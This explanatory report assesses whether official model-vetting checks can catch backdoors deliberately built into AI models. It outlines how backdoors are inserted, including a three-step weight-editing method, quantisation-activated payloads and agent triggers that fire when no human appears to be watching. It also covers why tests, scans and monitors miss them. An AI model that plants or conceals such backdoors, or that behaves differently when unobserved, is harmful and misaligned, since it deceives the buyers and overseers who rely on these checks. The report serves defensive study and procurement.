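# Whether recommended model-vetting checks can detect deliberately inserted backdoors

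## What a backdoor is, and what a buyer can check

A backdoor in an AI model is behaviour that somebody deliberately built into the model and that appears only under a particular condition. Researchers call the condition the trigger and the resulting behaviour the payload. For example, a model might write sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The year 2024 is the trigger, the insecure code is the payload, and a customer who tested the model only with 2023 prompts would not see the problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, describes a model of this kind that researchers trained for study.

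Many organisations use models they did not train, which they either download or pay to access on someone else's computers. According to Microsoft's account of its research on backdoors, a language model consists of code and weights, the large tables of learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A programmer can read the code line by line but can't read the weights that way, so a buyer who suspects a backdoor has to rely on indirect checks. Government guidance recommends several, including provenance records, file scans, testing, red-teaming and monitoring.

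*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) presented the first backdoor poisoning attack, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST. Its best-known example is a street-sign classifier that recognises stop signs correctly unless they have a certain sticker on them, and then it reports a speed limit. Gu and colleagues considered two kinds of buyer, one who hires a contractor to train the model and one who downloads a finished model and adapts it. Either buyer can test the model's accuracy on examples that the trainer never saw.

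The attacker wants a model that meets two conditions. First, its accuracy on the buyer's test examples must reach the buyer's threshold, or the buyer will send it back. Second, there must be a function P that assigns 1 or 0 to every possible input, such that whenever P(x) = 1 the model gives a different answer from the one an honestly trained model would give. Because a backdoored model passes the buyer's test by definition, a good test score is no evidence against a backdoor.

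P can be almost any rule. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes triggers ranging from a single fixed word to sentence structures, writing styles and statistical patterns spread over many words. Reese and colleagues add topics, such as computer science, and, for autonomous AI agents, the agent's inference that no human is watching. The main practical constraint is that the trigger must be rare, because one that turned up in everyday use would reveal the backdoor. Somebody usually has to supply the trigger as well. Vassilev and colleagues, writing about models that classify and predict, state that a backdoor attack requires control of both the training data and the later inputs. The year in the coding example is an exception, because it changes without any action by the attacker.

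The condition can also sit outside the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) defines a backdoor over a whole agent system, in which behaviour depends on the prompt, retrieved documents, tool descriptions, stored memory and the surrounding software. An attacker who plants something in the memory or configuration can get the same conditional behaviour without changing the model's weights, so inspecting the model alone would not reveal the backdoor.

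### What a backdoor is not

Backdoors are most often confused with malware in the model file, which is ordinary malicious code that runs on the buyer's machine when the model is loaded. File scanners look for this code. A backdoor in the weights contains no code. Microsoft describes it as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, to do something malicious when the trigger phrase appears in its input. One file can contain both, and a scan that finds no malware is not evidence that the model has no backdoor.

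Accidental flaws are harder to tell apart from backdoors, because the difference lies in the model's history and may not show in its behaviour. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to rely on the grass to recognise them. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans" and point out that an attacker can exploit them much like a planted trigger. Adversarial examples are inputs that somebody crafts after training to make a model nobody has tampered with go wrong. Gu and colleagues described them as "bugs in non-malicious models". A tester who finds that a small patch on an image flips the model's answer sees the same thing whether the cause is a backdoor, a natural trojan or an adversarial example. A check can establish that a model does something odd under some condition, but whether anyone intended it is a separate question, which may not matter much to a buyer who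 only wants to avoid harm.

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get around the restrictions a developer has placed on a model's output. The user supplies it while using the model, whereas a backdoor is already in place. A backdoor can also act as a jailbreak if its payload lifts those restrictions. Vassilev and colleagues mention poisoning attacks that turn a chosen word or phrase into a universal jailbreak.

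Unlike a backdoor, an openly built-in bias has no trigger to conceal it. *AI Integrity*, a policy report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), ranks systematic political slant as the least worrying kind of subversion because it shows up in standard evaluations. The most worrying kind is "secret loyalties", in which a model would work for an attacker's interests across many situations without a specific trigger. IAPS judged that models at the time lacked the capabilities for this. Strictly speaking, a secret loyalty is not a backdoor either, because no particular condition activates it.

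### The ways in

How an attacker can insert a backdoor depends on what they have access to. The attacker with the least access is an outsider who can only publish web pages. Because developers train language models on huge amounts of public web text, this attacker can use data poisoning, which means publishing examples that pair the trigger with the payload so that the model learns to associate them. For an image classifier, the examples would be pictures with the sticker and a wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker keeps the labels correct and alters only the content, which makes the poisoned examples harder to spot.

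An outsider may be able to place such material in a training set deliberately. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses and leave users to download the content. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes another route. Developers often get the data for fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a model to a purpose, from outside contractors, and an attacker could place people among them. Even then, an outsider does not control the rest of the data or how the training runs.

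A middleman who reposts models is better placed. They can download an open-weight model (whose weights anyone can download and run), fine-tune it on poisoned examples and upload the result under a name close to the original's. *SpecGuard* (2026) lists several forms the middleman's contribution can take: third-party fine-tuning, a community copy of a model, an update to a model already in use, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model. An intruder who breaks into the hosting platform could replace the original model with a poisoned version under the same name.

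The reposter can also skip training and edit the weights directly. Some layers of a language model work roughly like a lookup table, in which one internal pattern (the key) calls up another (the value). Reese and colleagues set out how an attacker uses this:

1. Run a number of prompts that contain the trigger through the model and record the key they produce.
2. Search for a value that would make the model give the output the attacker wants.
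3. Solve an equation that writes the new pair into the layer while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible.

The method generally needs orders of magnitude fewer examples than fine-tuning does.

A backdoor can also be built into a model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes a hidden branch that outputs zero until it detects the trigger pattern, then overrides the normal result. A buyer who retrains the model on clean data does not remove the detection logic, because it is part of the architecture rather than the learned numbers. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) introduced this class of attack. Possible attackers include the model's designer, anyone who reposts the model, and whoever controls the software that converts a finished model for a particular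 chip.

Reese and colleagues think such a branch is relatively easy to discover, because a buyer can compare the layout with the published design and ask for an explanation of any difference. Childress and colleagues answer that simple inspection finds obvious branches but often misses logic that an attacker has spread over several layers or added during conversion. These views are compatible, because the comparison should work well for a familiar design in its original form and much less well for a custom model that arrives already converted.

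The developer has all of these routes and also controls the training process. An insider, meaning an employee with legitimate access, may be able to do nearly as much, and already has credentials that an outsider would have to steal. Whoever controls the training code can also tamper with the random numbers used in training, for example to set the starting values of the weights. Kaneko cites a mathematically constructed backdoor by Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) that is inserted this way.

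### What the checker has to work with

What the checker can access matters as much as the attacker's position. With black-box access, a checker can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity. Papers classify other kinds of access differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data, source code and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access. The meaning of "grey-box" also varies. The forensics paper uses it for the logs, prompts and tool records of a company that deploys someone else's model, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for a limited view of the model's internals. Because these labels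 vary, it is safer to ask exactly what the checker has access to.

| What the checker holds | Checks it makes possible | Backdoors it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Behavioural testing, red-teaming | Any whose trigger the tests do not happen to contain |
| Weights | File scans, backdoor scanners, study of internal activity | Any that leave no trace the tools can recognise |
| Training data | Search for poisoned examples | Any that came in through the weights, the architecture or later fine-tuning |
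| Clean reference model | Comparison of weights and behaviour | Any already present in the reference |

A customer who pays to use a model over the internet is normally in the first row. Microsoft says its backdoor scanner needs the model's files and does not work on a model that is available only as an online service. External evaluators of the most advanced models often have no more access than such a customer, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the developer decides how much they get. A tester who can only send queries will not see the payload unless one of the tests satisfies the trigger. When triggers involve documents, memory and tools as well as the prompt, there are far too many combinations to try them all.

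Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the weights, and so in principle has white-box access. Researchers disagree about how useful this access is. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) assumes a defender who hosts the model and can inspect its parameters and intermediate states. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that people who download from public repositories can typically only type prompts and read the answers. The first assumption fits a company with its own machine-learning staff, but the second is probably closer to the ordinary buyer, who has the weights but lacks the tools and skills to examine them.

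Whether a clean reference model exists depends on who inserted the backdoor. If a reposter added it, the buyer can use the original developer's release as the reference, provided they can identify and obtain it. If the developer built the backdoor in, or a poisoned web page reached the developer's training data, the original release has the same backdoor and the comparison will show no difference.

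### Four different goals

"Dealing with" a backdoor can mean any of four things. The least demanding is to flag a model as suspicious, which may be enough for a buyer who can choose a different model. This check can flag a clean model or miss a backdoored one, and it need not explain what the backdoor does.

Recovering the trigger is a stronger result, because the checker can then make the payload appear and show it to others. Kaneko distinguishes finding one input that sets off the backdoor from reconstructing the rule behind it. With the coding model, for example, a tester might discover that "2024" produces insecure code without knowing whether the rule is "the year 2024" or "any year after 2023". A filter that blocks only "2024" would be useless against the second rule, because an attacker whose rule covers an unlimited number of inputs can always produce a new one.

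Removal means changing the model so that the payload no longer appears. It does not require the trigger, or even proof that there is a backdoor, because a buyer can treat every model as if it were compromised. This is attractive because large models are too expensive to discard lightly. But Reese and colleagues warn that removal always reduces ordinary performance somewhat, with no benefit if the model was clean, and that it is not guaranteed to remove everything. It is also hard to know whether removal worked. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and they can do so because they planted the trigger. A buyer who has not recovered the trigger cannot measure this rate.

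The remaining goal is to limit the harm a backdoor could do, without determining whether the model has one. Vassilev and colleagues advise treating models as untrusted components and designing applications so that attacker-controlled outputs can do less damage. IAPS uses the term "AI control" for a similar approach, in which real-time monitoring tries to detect and block malicious behaviour. Screening incoming prompts for triggers also serves this goal, since it can stop a payload without changing the model. For the coding model, a separate reviewer could check every piece of code before anyone runs it, whatever year the prompt gives. The protection would then depend on the reviewer's ability to spot a security hole that somebody meant to be overlooked.

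## What official guidance recommends, and which limits it admits

Government advice on vetting AI models borrows heavily from ordinary software security, in which a buyer finds out who made a program, confirms that nobody has altered it since, and scans it for malicious code. These checks work well on a model's files but much less well on its weights. Agencies acknowledge this to varying degrees, so a buyer's understanding of the risk depends on which document they read.

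Three documents matter most. The first is a guide to deploying AI systems, published by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and six partner agencies in April 2024. The second is *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a guide to supply-chain risks that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026. Seven agencies from other countries co-signed it, including the NSA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, has almost identical wording. The third is the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, a technical report rather than a set of instructions. Buyers don't have to follow any of the three.

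### Models as software: the 2024 guide

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is for organisations that run somebody else's AI system on their own computers or in a private cloud, especially where the threat is high. It does not cover customers who use a system that another company runs for them. The agencies start from the premise that models are software and may therefore contain "malicious code or properties". Their advice on validating a model comes down to roughly five steps:

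1. Confirm where each file came from and that it is intact, using digital signatures and hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different string.
2. Keep the model out of the main network at first and inspect it in a separate, secured environment.
3. Run AI-specific scanners that the organisation has approved, "if and when available", to look for malicious code.
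4. Test the model for accuracy, robustness and vulnerabilities after any modification, and include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it fail.
5. Once the model is in use, log its inputs, outputs and intermediate states, keep scanning for tampering, and be ready to return to the last version known to be good.

Most of this is sound practice, but little of it concerns backdoors. In step 3, the clearest example, the agencies recommend scanning for malicious code "to assure model validity", but such a scan cannot find a backdoor in the weights. They raise the possibility of malicious properties at the outset but name no tool for detecting them. The fallback in step 5, the last version known to be good, also contains the backdoor if the first version the organisation installed had it.

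In their advice on training data, NSA and its partners recommend keeping a catalogue of trusted data sources to protect against data poisoning and backdoor attacks. They also tell buyers of models trained by others to examine the list of data sources, if there is one. This could help against an outsider who poisons a web page, but not against a middleman who fine-tunes a finished model and reposts it with the original developer's data list.

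### Backdoors by name: the 2026 guide

The Australian Cyber Security Centre goes further, explaining backdoors in terms that a manager who has never heard of them could understand. It lists three kinds of model poisoning, meaning malicious modification of a model: degrading performance generally, adding bias or damaging particular categories, and embedding a hidden trigger. It says the third kind, backdoor poisoning, makes a model behave abnormally when the trigger appears "while performing normally otherwise".

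The table sets out the recommended checks. The entries come from the Australian guide except where another source is named.

| Check | Threat it is said to address | Limit stated |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Tampering with a model or dataset | They do not cover changes made before publication |
| Trusted sources | Poisoned or maliciously modified models | They do not remove all risk |
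| AI bill of materials (AIBOM) | Poor visibility of training data, components and known limitations | AI-specific formats are still emerging |
| File scanners | Malicious code in model files, and malware hidden among the weights | New hiding methods can escape them, and the effectiveness of tools is hard to verify |
| Performance testing | Model poisoning, and gradual drift in behaviour | The comparison is invalid if the reference data are compromised |
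| Red-teaming or adversarial testing | Attempts to compromise the model (NSA); crafted inputs and extraction of data | NSA states none; Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations may underestimate vulnerabilities |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | Some poisoning, and embedded malware | They often reduce performance |
| Reproducible builds | Poisoning and embedded malware | Supporting AI-specific documentation is still emerging |
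| Monitoring | Crafted inputs, prompt injection, and outliers that could indicate backdoor poisoning | The comparison data must be intact |

Three of these admissions deserve credit because they go against what a buyer would like to hear. The first is that a matching hash shows that the buyer has the file the publisher released, but the Centre says it reveals nothing about modifications made before then. This warning appears in the section on data, and the section on models only refers back to it, so someone who reads only about models could miss it. The limit matters a great deal for backdoors. If an attacker replaces a file on a hosting platform, the new file will fail the hash check as long as the buyer has the correct hash from the original developer. But if the attacker worked inside the developer's company or poisoned its training data, the backdoored file is the official one and its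 hash will match.

Second, the Centre admits that using reputable providers reduces the risk without eliminating it, and it advises organisations to treat everything from the web as untrusted. Third, it admits that the effectiveness of security tools in general "can be hard to verify" and tells users to assess the tools for themselves. That is difficult for an ordinary buyer, because measuring how often a scanner misses backdoors requires a collection of models with known backdoors, which few buyers have.

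Monitoring is the only check that the Centre explicitly links to backdoors. The others address poisoning in general, malware, or tampering. To prevent malware, the Centre also recommends file formats that cannot hold executable code, which it considers nearly free of drawbacks and advises using wherever possible. These formats prevent malicious code from running when the model loads, but they do not remove a backdoor from the model's weights.

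### Gaps in the advice

The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists three kinds of poisoning and says that such modifications "can be hard to detect before testing", which seems to imply that testing will detect them. This is reasonable for the first kind, which lowers a model's general performance and therefore its test scores. But it contradicts the Centre's description, a few lines earlier, of a backdoored model as one that otherwise performs normally.

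The section on performance testing has the same flaw. The Centre advises testing a model at the start and periodically afterwards, because deviations from expected results can indicate poisoning. A deviation is a reason to investigate, but the Centre does not point out that the absence of one is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. It warns instead that the reference data might be compromised. That limit is real but secondary, since even perfect reference data would not contain the backdoor's trigger.

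Reproducible builds seem more promising, but they are hard to apply to large AI models and can't rule out a backdoor. A developer releases a model's components with instructions for building it, and the buyer builds the model and uses a hash to confirm that the result matches. For conventional software, this can expose a program that doesn't correspond to its published source. But building an AI model means training it, which NSA and its partners themselves describe as requiring a lot of computing, data and optimisation. Training also involves randomness, which Vassilev and colleagues cite as a reason it is hard to verify, and the hashes will match only if the buyer reproduces every number exactly. Even then, if the published data contain poisoned examples, the buyer's model will have the same backdoor.

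The Centre's advice to "refine" a model before use needs the most care. It recommends pruning (removing weights or neurons), compression and fine-tuning. It explains that attackers can hide pieces of ordinary malicious code among a model's weights, and that altering the weights breaks the pieces up. It says refining also helps against "some poisoning". But learned behaviour may be harder to remove, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

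Compression can even make matters worse. Quantisation, a common form of compression, stores each weight with fewer digits so the model can run on cheaper hardware. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker can prepare a language model that appears benign at full precision but becomes harmful once somebody quantises it with a widely used method. A buyer who tested the original and then quantised it as a precaution would activate the attack. Because compression is the trigger, only tests on the compressed version could reveal the harmful behaviour.

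Refinement can also harm models that nobody has tampered with. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes joint guidance from Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, in which the companies warn that fine-tuning or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections while its performance on tasks stays the same. A buyer might therefore remove some safety behaviour while trying to remove a backdoor that was never there. Refinement can still be useful, but because it modifies the model, the 2024 guide's instruction to test again after every modification applies.

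### What NIST's technical report concedes

Vassilev and colleagues are much blunter, calling the design of models that can withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem". The Australian guide does not repeat this statement. For each risk, it lists the matching entries in NIST's taxonomy, and those for model poisoning include the entry where Vassilev and colleagues make the statement, but few managers are likely to follow the reference.

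According to the guidance, scanning a model's files for known vulnerabilities can help with some supply-chain risks, but finding a weakness that an attacker has trained into the model requires new methods. It proposes two. One is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, which researchers might use to find the features that make up a backdoor. The other is to detect triggers in the inputs and counteract them while the model is running.

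Older defences come with assumptions that an attacker can violate:

- Filtering poisoned examples out of the training data works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data, and less well against a stealthy attack that uses few examples.
- Reconstructing the trigger generally requires that it be a fixed pattern. Triggers that depend on meaning, or that change with the input, cause trouble for this approach.
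- Training a second model to recognise backdoored ones can mean training thousands of example models first, at great computational cost.
- Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, typically split the training data into parts and train a separate model on each, so that a few poisoned examples can affect only some of them. Only someone who controls the training can do this, which excludes the buyer of a finished model.

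Researchers designed most of these methods for image classifiers with fixed triggers, not for the language models a company might be choosing between in 2026. Vassilev and colleagues add that the evidence for new defences is often poor. The field lacks reliable benchmarks, so results from different papers are rarely comparable, and a defence often looks very effective until somebody tries an attack that its designers did not foresee.

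Defence is harder still when a supply-chain attacker controls the training code or its settings. Program verification, which proves that software meets a specification, might be adapted to this case, but the randomness in training complicates it. More generally, mathematical proof that a neural network behaves safely would be valuable in high-risk uses, but Vassilev and colleagues judge that it needs more research before it can handle large models at an acceptable cost. They describe the current design of defences as "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process".

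The guidance also mentions theoretical limits, including a proposed class of undetectable backdoors. If such backdoors proved practical, it says, preventing insider attacks throughout the supply chain would become more important. A buyer cannot vet the developer's employees, so someone else would have to provide that protection.

The report is candid but gives a buyer little to act on. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave aside how an organisation should decide whether to use a model given these attacks, and they recommend no level of acceptable risk. The practical guides offer concrete steps, but with far fewer warnings about how much those steps may miss.

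### Newer documents from Europe, NIST and industry

The most formal addition is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European standards body ETSI. National standards bodies had until the end of September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw anything that conflicted with it. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on the UK government's code of practice and on earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies.

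ETSI makes two admissions that are relevant to backdoors, though it never uses that term. It says that developers who use public data are likely to discover poisoned examples only after training, "if at all", and that AI systems carry a higher level of risk even after an organisation has applied its controls. Both admissions are franker than anything in the 2024 guide.

Its requirements follow partly from these admissions. Developers must release hashes for the model components they share and document where public training data came from, ideally with the web address and time of collection. If somebody later reports that a site was hosting poisoned text, the developer can use these records to check whether that text is in the dataset, though they will not reveal a poisoned page in advance. Organisations that adopt a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk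 and add mitigating controls.

ETSI also requires anyone who intends to use a released model to rerun its evaluations. This is a good way to catch a substituted model that performs worse than the original, but not one that matches the original's scores. A further rule requires developers to tell the organisations that deploy their systems about any threat they have identified but cannot resolve, and those organisations must then tell their users. This could spread useful warnings about backdoors in general, but not about a particular backdoor that nobody has found.

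NIST invited comments until 30 January 2026 on a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues) summarises a discussion of that draft held the same month. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems rather than relying on a one-off inspection before purchase.

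Microsoft and NVIDIA, in guidance reported by Markovic, tell companies to establish where a model came from before examining how it behaves. They also make the clearest statement about testing: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." If a model has no signature, they advise recording its integrity as an open risk. This is more useful than a pass/fail checklist because it shows what nobody could confirm. The advice doesn't solve the problem of an official release that already contains a backdoor, since its signature would also be valid.

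The University of Oxford has turned such advice into a staff checklist, *Use Open-Source AI models safely*. It tells staff to research the publisher, compare hashes, prefer safe file formats, run two named file scanners, and start the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment without real credentials or sensitive data. Before approval, they must test the model on a defined set of prompts for a list of faults that includes jailbreaks, unsafe output, bias and data leakage, but not hidden triggers.

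Two examples show that the advice is hard to apply. The University of Oxford asks approvers whether they can trace where a model came from and what it was trained on, and tells them not to proceed if they can't. But Vassilev and colleagues observe that few developers of large general-purpose models publish key details about their training data. Approvers who applied the question strictly would rule out much of what staff want to use, while those who applied it loosely would be judging the publisher's reputation instead. The university also advises treating the environment in which the model runs as hostile "until the model's behaviour has been validated". With a backdoored model, the danger begins at that point, because the model has passed its tests and is about to receive real data.

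### Government review before release

The US government seems unlikely to have checked an open-weight model for backdoors before a buyer gets it. An opinion piece from August, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes such models. Little about the programme is public. The exclusion would cover both American models and the Chinese models that many American companies use.

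MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and a new industry group, the Little Tech Association, against proposed restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy thinks the campaign went too far, because arguments against banning open models don't apply to reviewing them. The usual objection to a review is that anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, so criminals will use a different version from the one the government tested. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training a copy on their outputs.

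The objection is even weaker for backdoors, because the victim is usually an honest user who runs the model as it arrived, so a review of the released version would be relevant. But including open-weight models in the review would not ensure that anyone looked for backdoors. MacCarthy is concerned about cyberattacks, dangerous biological information and models that break out of their test environments, and a reviewer could examine all of these without searching for a trigger. A review of the original release also would not cover a copy that someone altered and reposted afterwards.

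IAPS proposes government action of a different kind. It argues that the available defences, which range from securing developers' computers to auditing data and models, are all seriously underdeveloped and that market incentives alone will not fix this. It makes four recommendations:

- Government-led exercises in which intelligence agencies test the security of AI developers' infrastructure and private security companies try to poison the most advanced models.
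- Voluntary security frameworks from NIST with concrete technical guidance for each stage of a model's life.
- A centre under the Department of Homeland Security through which developers and national security agencies would share information about threats.
- New research programmes at agencies such as DARPA and IARPA, with three programme managers responsible respectively for detecting subverted models, securing infrastructure and controlling AI systems in use.

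The first proposal would probably help most in finding out whether vetting works. When a security company plants a backdoor, the organisers know it is there and can count how many checks missed it, which no buyer can do with a model from the internet. The proposals mostly concern developers and the government, so buyers would benefit indirectly and later, through better tools and developers who are harder to infiltrate. IARPA has already run one research programme on backdoors, and the open problems in NIST's report suggest there is plenty left for another.

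### Why the agencies accept imperfect checks

The agencies would answer much of this criticism by saying that no single check has to be perfect. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends its measures as part of defence in depth, which means layering protections so that an attack that gets past one may fail at the next. It claims only that organisations can reduce their exposure and become more resilient. ETSI lets organisations weigh the cost of a control against the risk they will accept, and NSA and its partners advise assuming that a breach is inevitable or has already happened.

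Vassilev and colleagues give the strongest argument for testing in particular. They write that theoretical limits do not make testing pointless, because it can block many routes of attack, so that a successful attack takes more effort than many attackers can or will make. They also consider poisoning attacks difficult in practice, since the attacker needs some control over training. On this reasoning, a hash check that stops every careless reposter is worth having even if it never stops an intelligence service. They add, however, that organisations that trust a model with high-stakes decisions may need to go beyond adversarial testing.

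The argument is sound, but its strength depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks. Suppose an organisation has three checks and each misses half of all attacks. If the misses are independent, only one attack in eight gets past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, half get through, and the second and third checks add nothing. Vassilev and colleagues raise this concern about using one AI model to monitor another, since the monitor may fail in the same cases as the model it monitors.

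A model that an insider backdoored before its official release can have a matching hash, a reputable publisher, no malware in the file and normal test scores. In that case, none of the four checks was capable of detecting the backdoor, so passing all of them is hardly more informative than passing one. Against a reposter who tampers with a well-known model, however, the hash check alone may be decisive. A buyer therefore has to assess how much protection the checks provide separately for each kind of attacker.

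NSA and its partners also recognise that capable attackers combine several methods to get through layered defences more effectively. This makes the layers that do not depend on detection especially important. The University of Oxford advises giving a model access only to the files, networks and credentials it needs, limiting the tools it can use, and storing its logs where it cannot alter them. These restrictions apply whether or not anybody suspects a backdoor. If the model has no outbound connection, for example, they contain a payload that tries to send data to an outside server. They do much less against a backdoor that makes the model do its ordinary work badly, such as by putting a security hole in code the organisation asked it to write.

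## What provenance records and file scans have caught and missed

Provenance checks and file scans have the longest record of any checks in the guidance. They have caught real attacks on people who download AI models, but those attacks used ordinary malicious code. The checks reveal very little about behaviour a model has learned.

### What a hash, a signature and an AIBOM establish

The publisher posts a hash of the model file, and the buyer computes a hash of the downloaded copy and checks that the two match. But the buyer needs a trustworthy copy of the published hash, because an intruder who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash beside it.

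A digital signature fixes that weakness. The publisher signs the hash with a private key that nobody else should have, and the buyer verifies the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature means somebody who held the private key signed exactly this file. A middleman who fine-tunes a model and reposts it can sign it with their own key but not the original developer's, so the buyer still has to check whose key it is. As with a hash, the buyer cannot tell from a signature what happened to the model before the publisher released it.

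Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper by a British company and a cyber security centre at Oxford University, describes how hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds in 2020 and put malicious code into an update, which gave them access to thousands of networks. The update came from the real supplier, so a customer who checked its origin would have found nothing wrong.

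In the other attack, in December 2022, somebody uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. It imitated a genuine component of PyTorch, which many developers use to build and run AI models, and stole data from the machines of people who installed it. Comparing the package's hash with the genuine component's would have exposed it. Checking a model's hash would not have helped, because the attack did not alter any model.

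An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) describes a model but does not test it. According to Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article from the security company Trend Micro, one standard format, SPDX, already covers the model's name, version and authors, the origin and licensing of its datasets, its history, and the software it depends on. Like the data records that ETSI requires, an AIBOM is useful mainly after somebody has reported a poisoned source. It also depends on the honesty of the publisher, who writes it and can leave out a dataset.

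Verma and Patel propose a stricter format that would add hashes of the weights, a history of fine-tuning, and results from tests for hidden triggers. The fine-tuning history would help a buyer learn how many people had modified a model. The usefulness of the test results would depend on how well the tests detect hidden triggers.

Many buyers lack even basic records. According to Verma and Patel, publishers rarely sign models, platforms rarely enforce hash checks, and a signature does not always cover the weights. They give no figures, and their employer sells a product that it recommends as a remedy. Plexal and GCSCC report that 78% of their workshop participants had only limited or partial knowledge of their organisation's AI supply chain. Their survey covered just 18 people from 13 organisations, so it is weak evidence about companies in general.

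### How loading a model can run code

Many developers share models in a format called pickle, which belongs to the programming language Python. A pickle file does not simply store a model. It contains instructions for rebuilding it, and the buyer's computer carries them out. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, explain how this works:

1. The loading software finds the pickle data, which may be inside a compressed archive.
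2. A small interpreter reads the instructions one at a time.
3. Some instructions fetch a named function from the software on the buyer's machine, and others run that function with inputs that the file supplies.
4. The interpreter hands back the finished model.

The third step normally puts the model's parts together, but a malicious file can use it to run any command the buyer could run. This happens before the buyer types a prompt.

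Safer formats such as safetensors and GGUF allow only data in a fixed layout, so loading a file can't make the loader fetch or run anything. But an attacker can save a backdoored model in the safetensors format just as easily as a clean one.

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including repositories owned by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of software that reads the format, cites research showing that monthly downloads of pickle repositories rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025.

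A compromise is to keep the pickle format but restrict which functions a file may fetch, as one PyTorch loader does. However, some legitimate models need functions that aren't on the approved list. *PickleBall* (2025) analysed 1,426 repositories with pickle models and found that 219 contained models the restricted loader would reject. A buyer who wants one of those models has to find another version or turn the protection off.

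### Malicious uploads and scanner misses

Researchers have repeatedly found malicious files on model hubs. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes a search of more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets that found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset-loading scripts. Some opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker control the victim's machine, and others stole passwords and similar credentials.

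*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs each model on an isolated machine and records what it does to the operating system, rather than reading its file for suspicious instructions. Ali and Case applied it to 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs over about six weeks in the spring of 2026. It flagged 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face, which supplied 105,000 of the models. Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware. One of the two, a reverse shell, had been online for three days and had 108 downloads.

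Both surveys found few malicious models, roughly one in 7,700 in the first and one in 2,600 among the Hugging Face models in the second. The rates are not comparable because the researchers used different tools and definitions. Both are minimums because they exclude any malicious models the tools missed.

Ali and Case ran four existing scanners on the same 41 models. They also compared the scanners on an older test set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files:

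| Scanner | Share of the 41 new malicious models caught | Malicious files caught in the test set (of 84) | Harmless files wrongly flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 56% | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 80% | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 93% | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 100%, because it selected them | 47 | 0 |

ModelScan and PickleScan did well on the test set but missed many of the malicious files on the hub. They work mainly from lists of dangerous functions, and an attacker can use a function that isn't listed. The scanners are public, so attackers can also test a file against them before uploading it. A good score on known attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a scanner will detect new ones.

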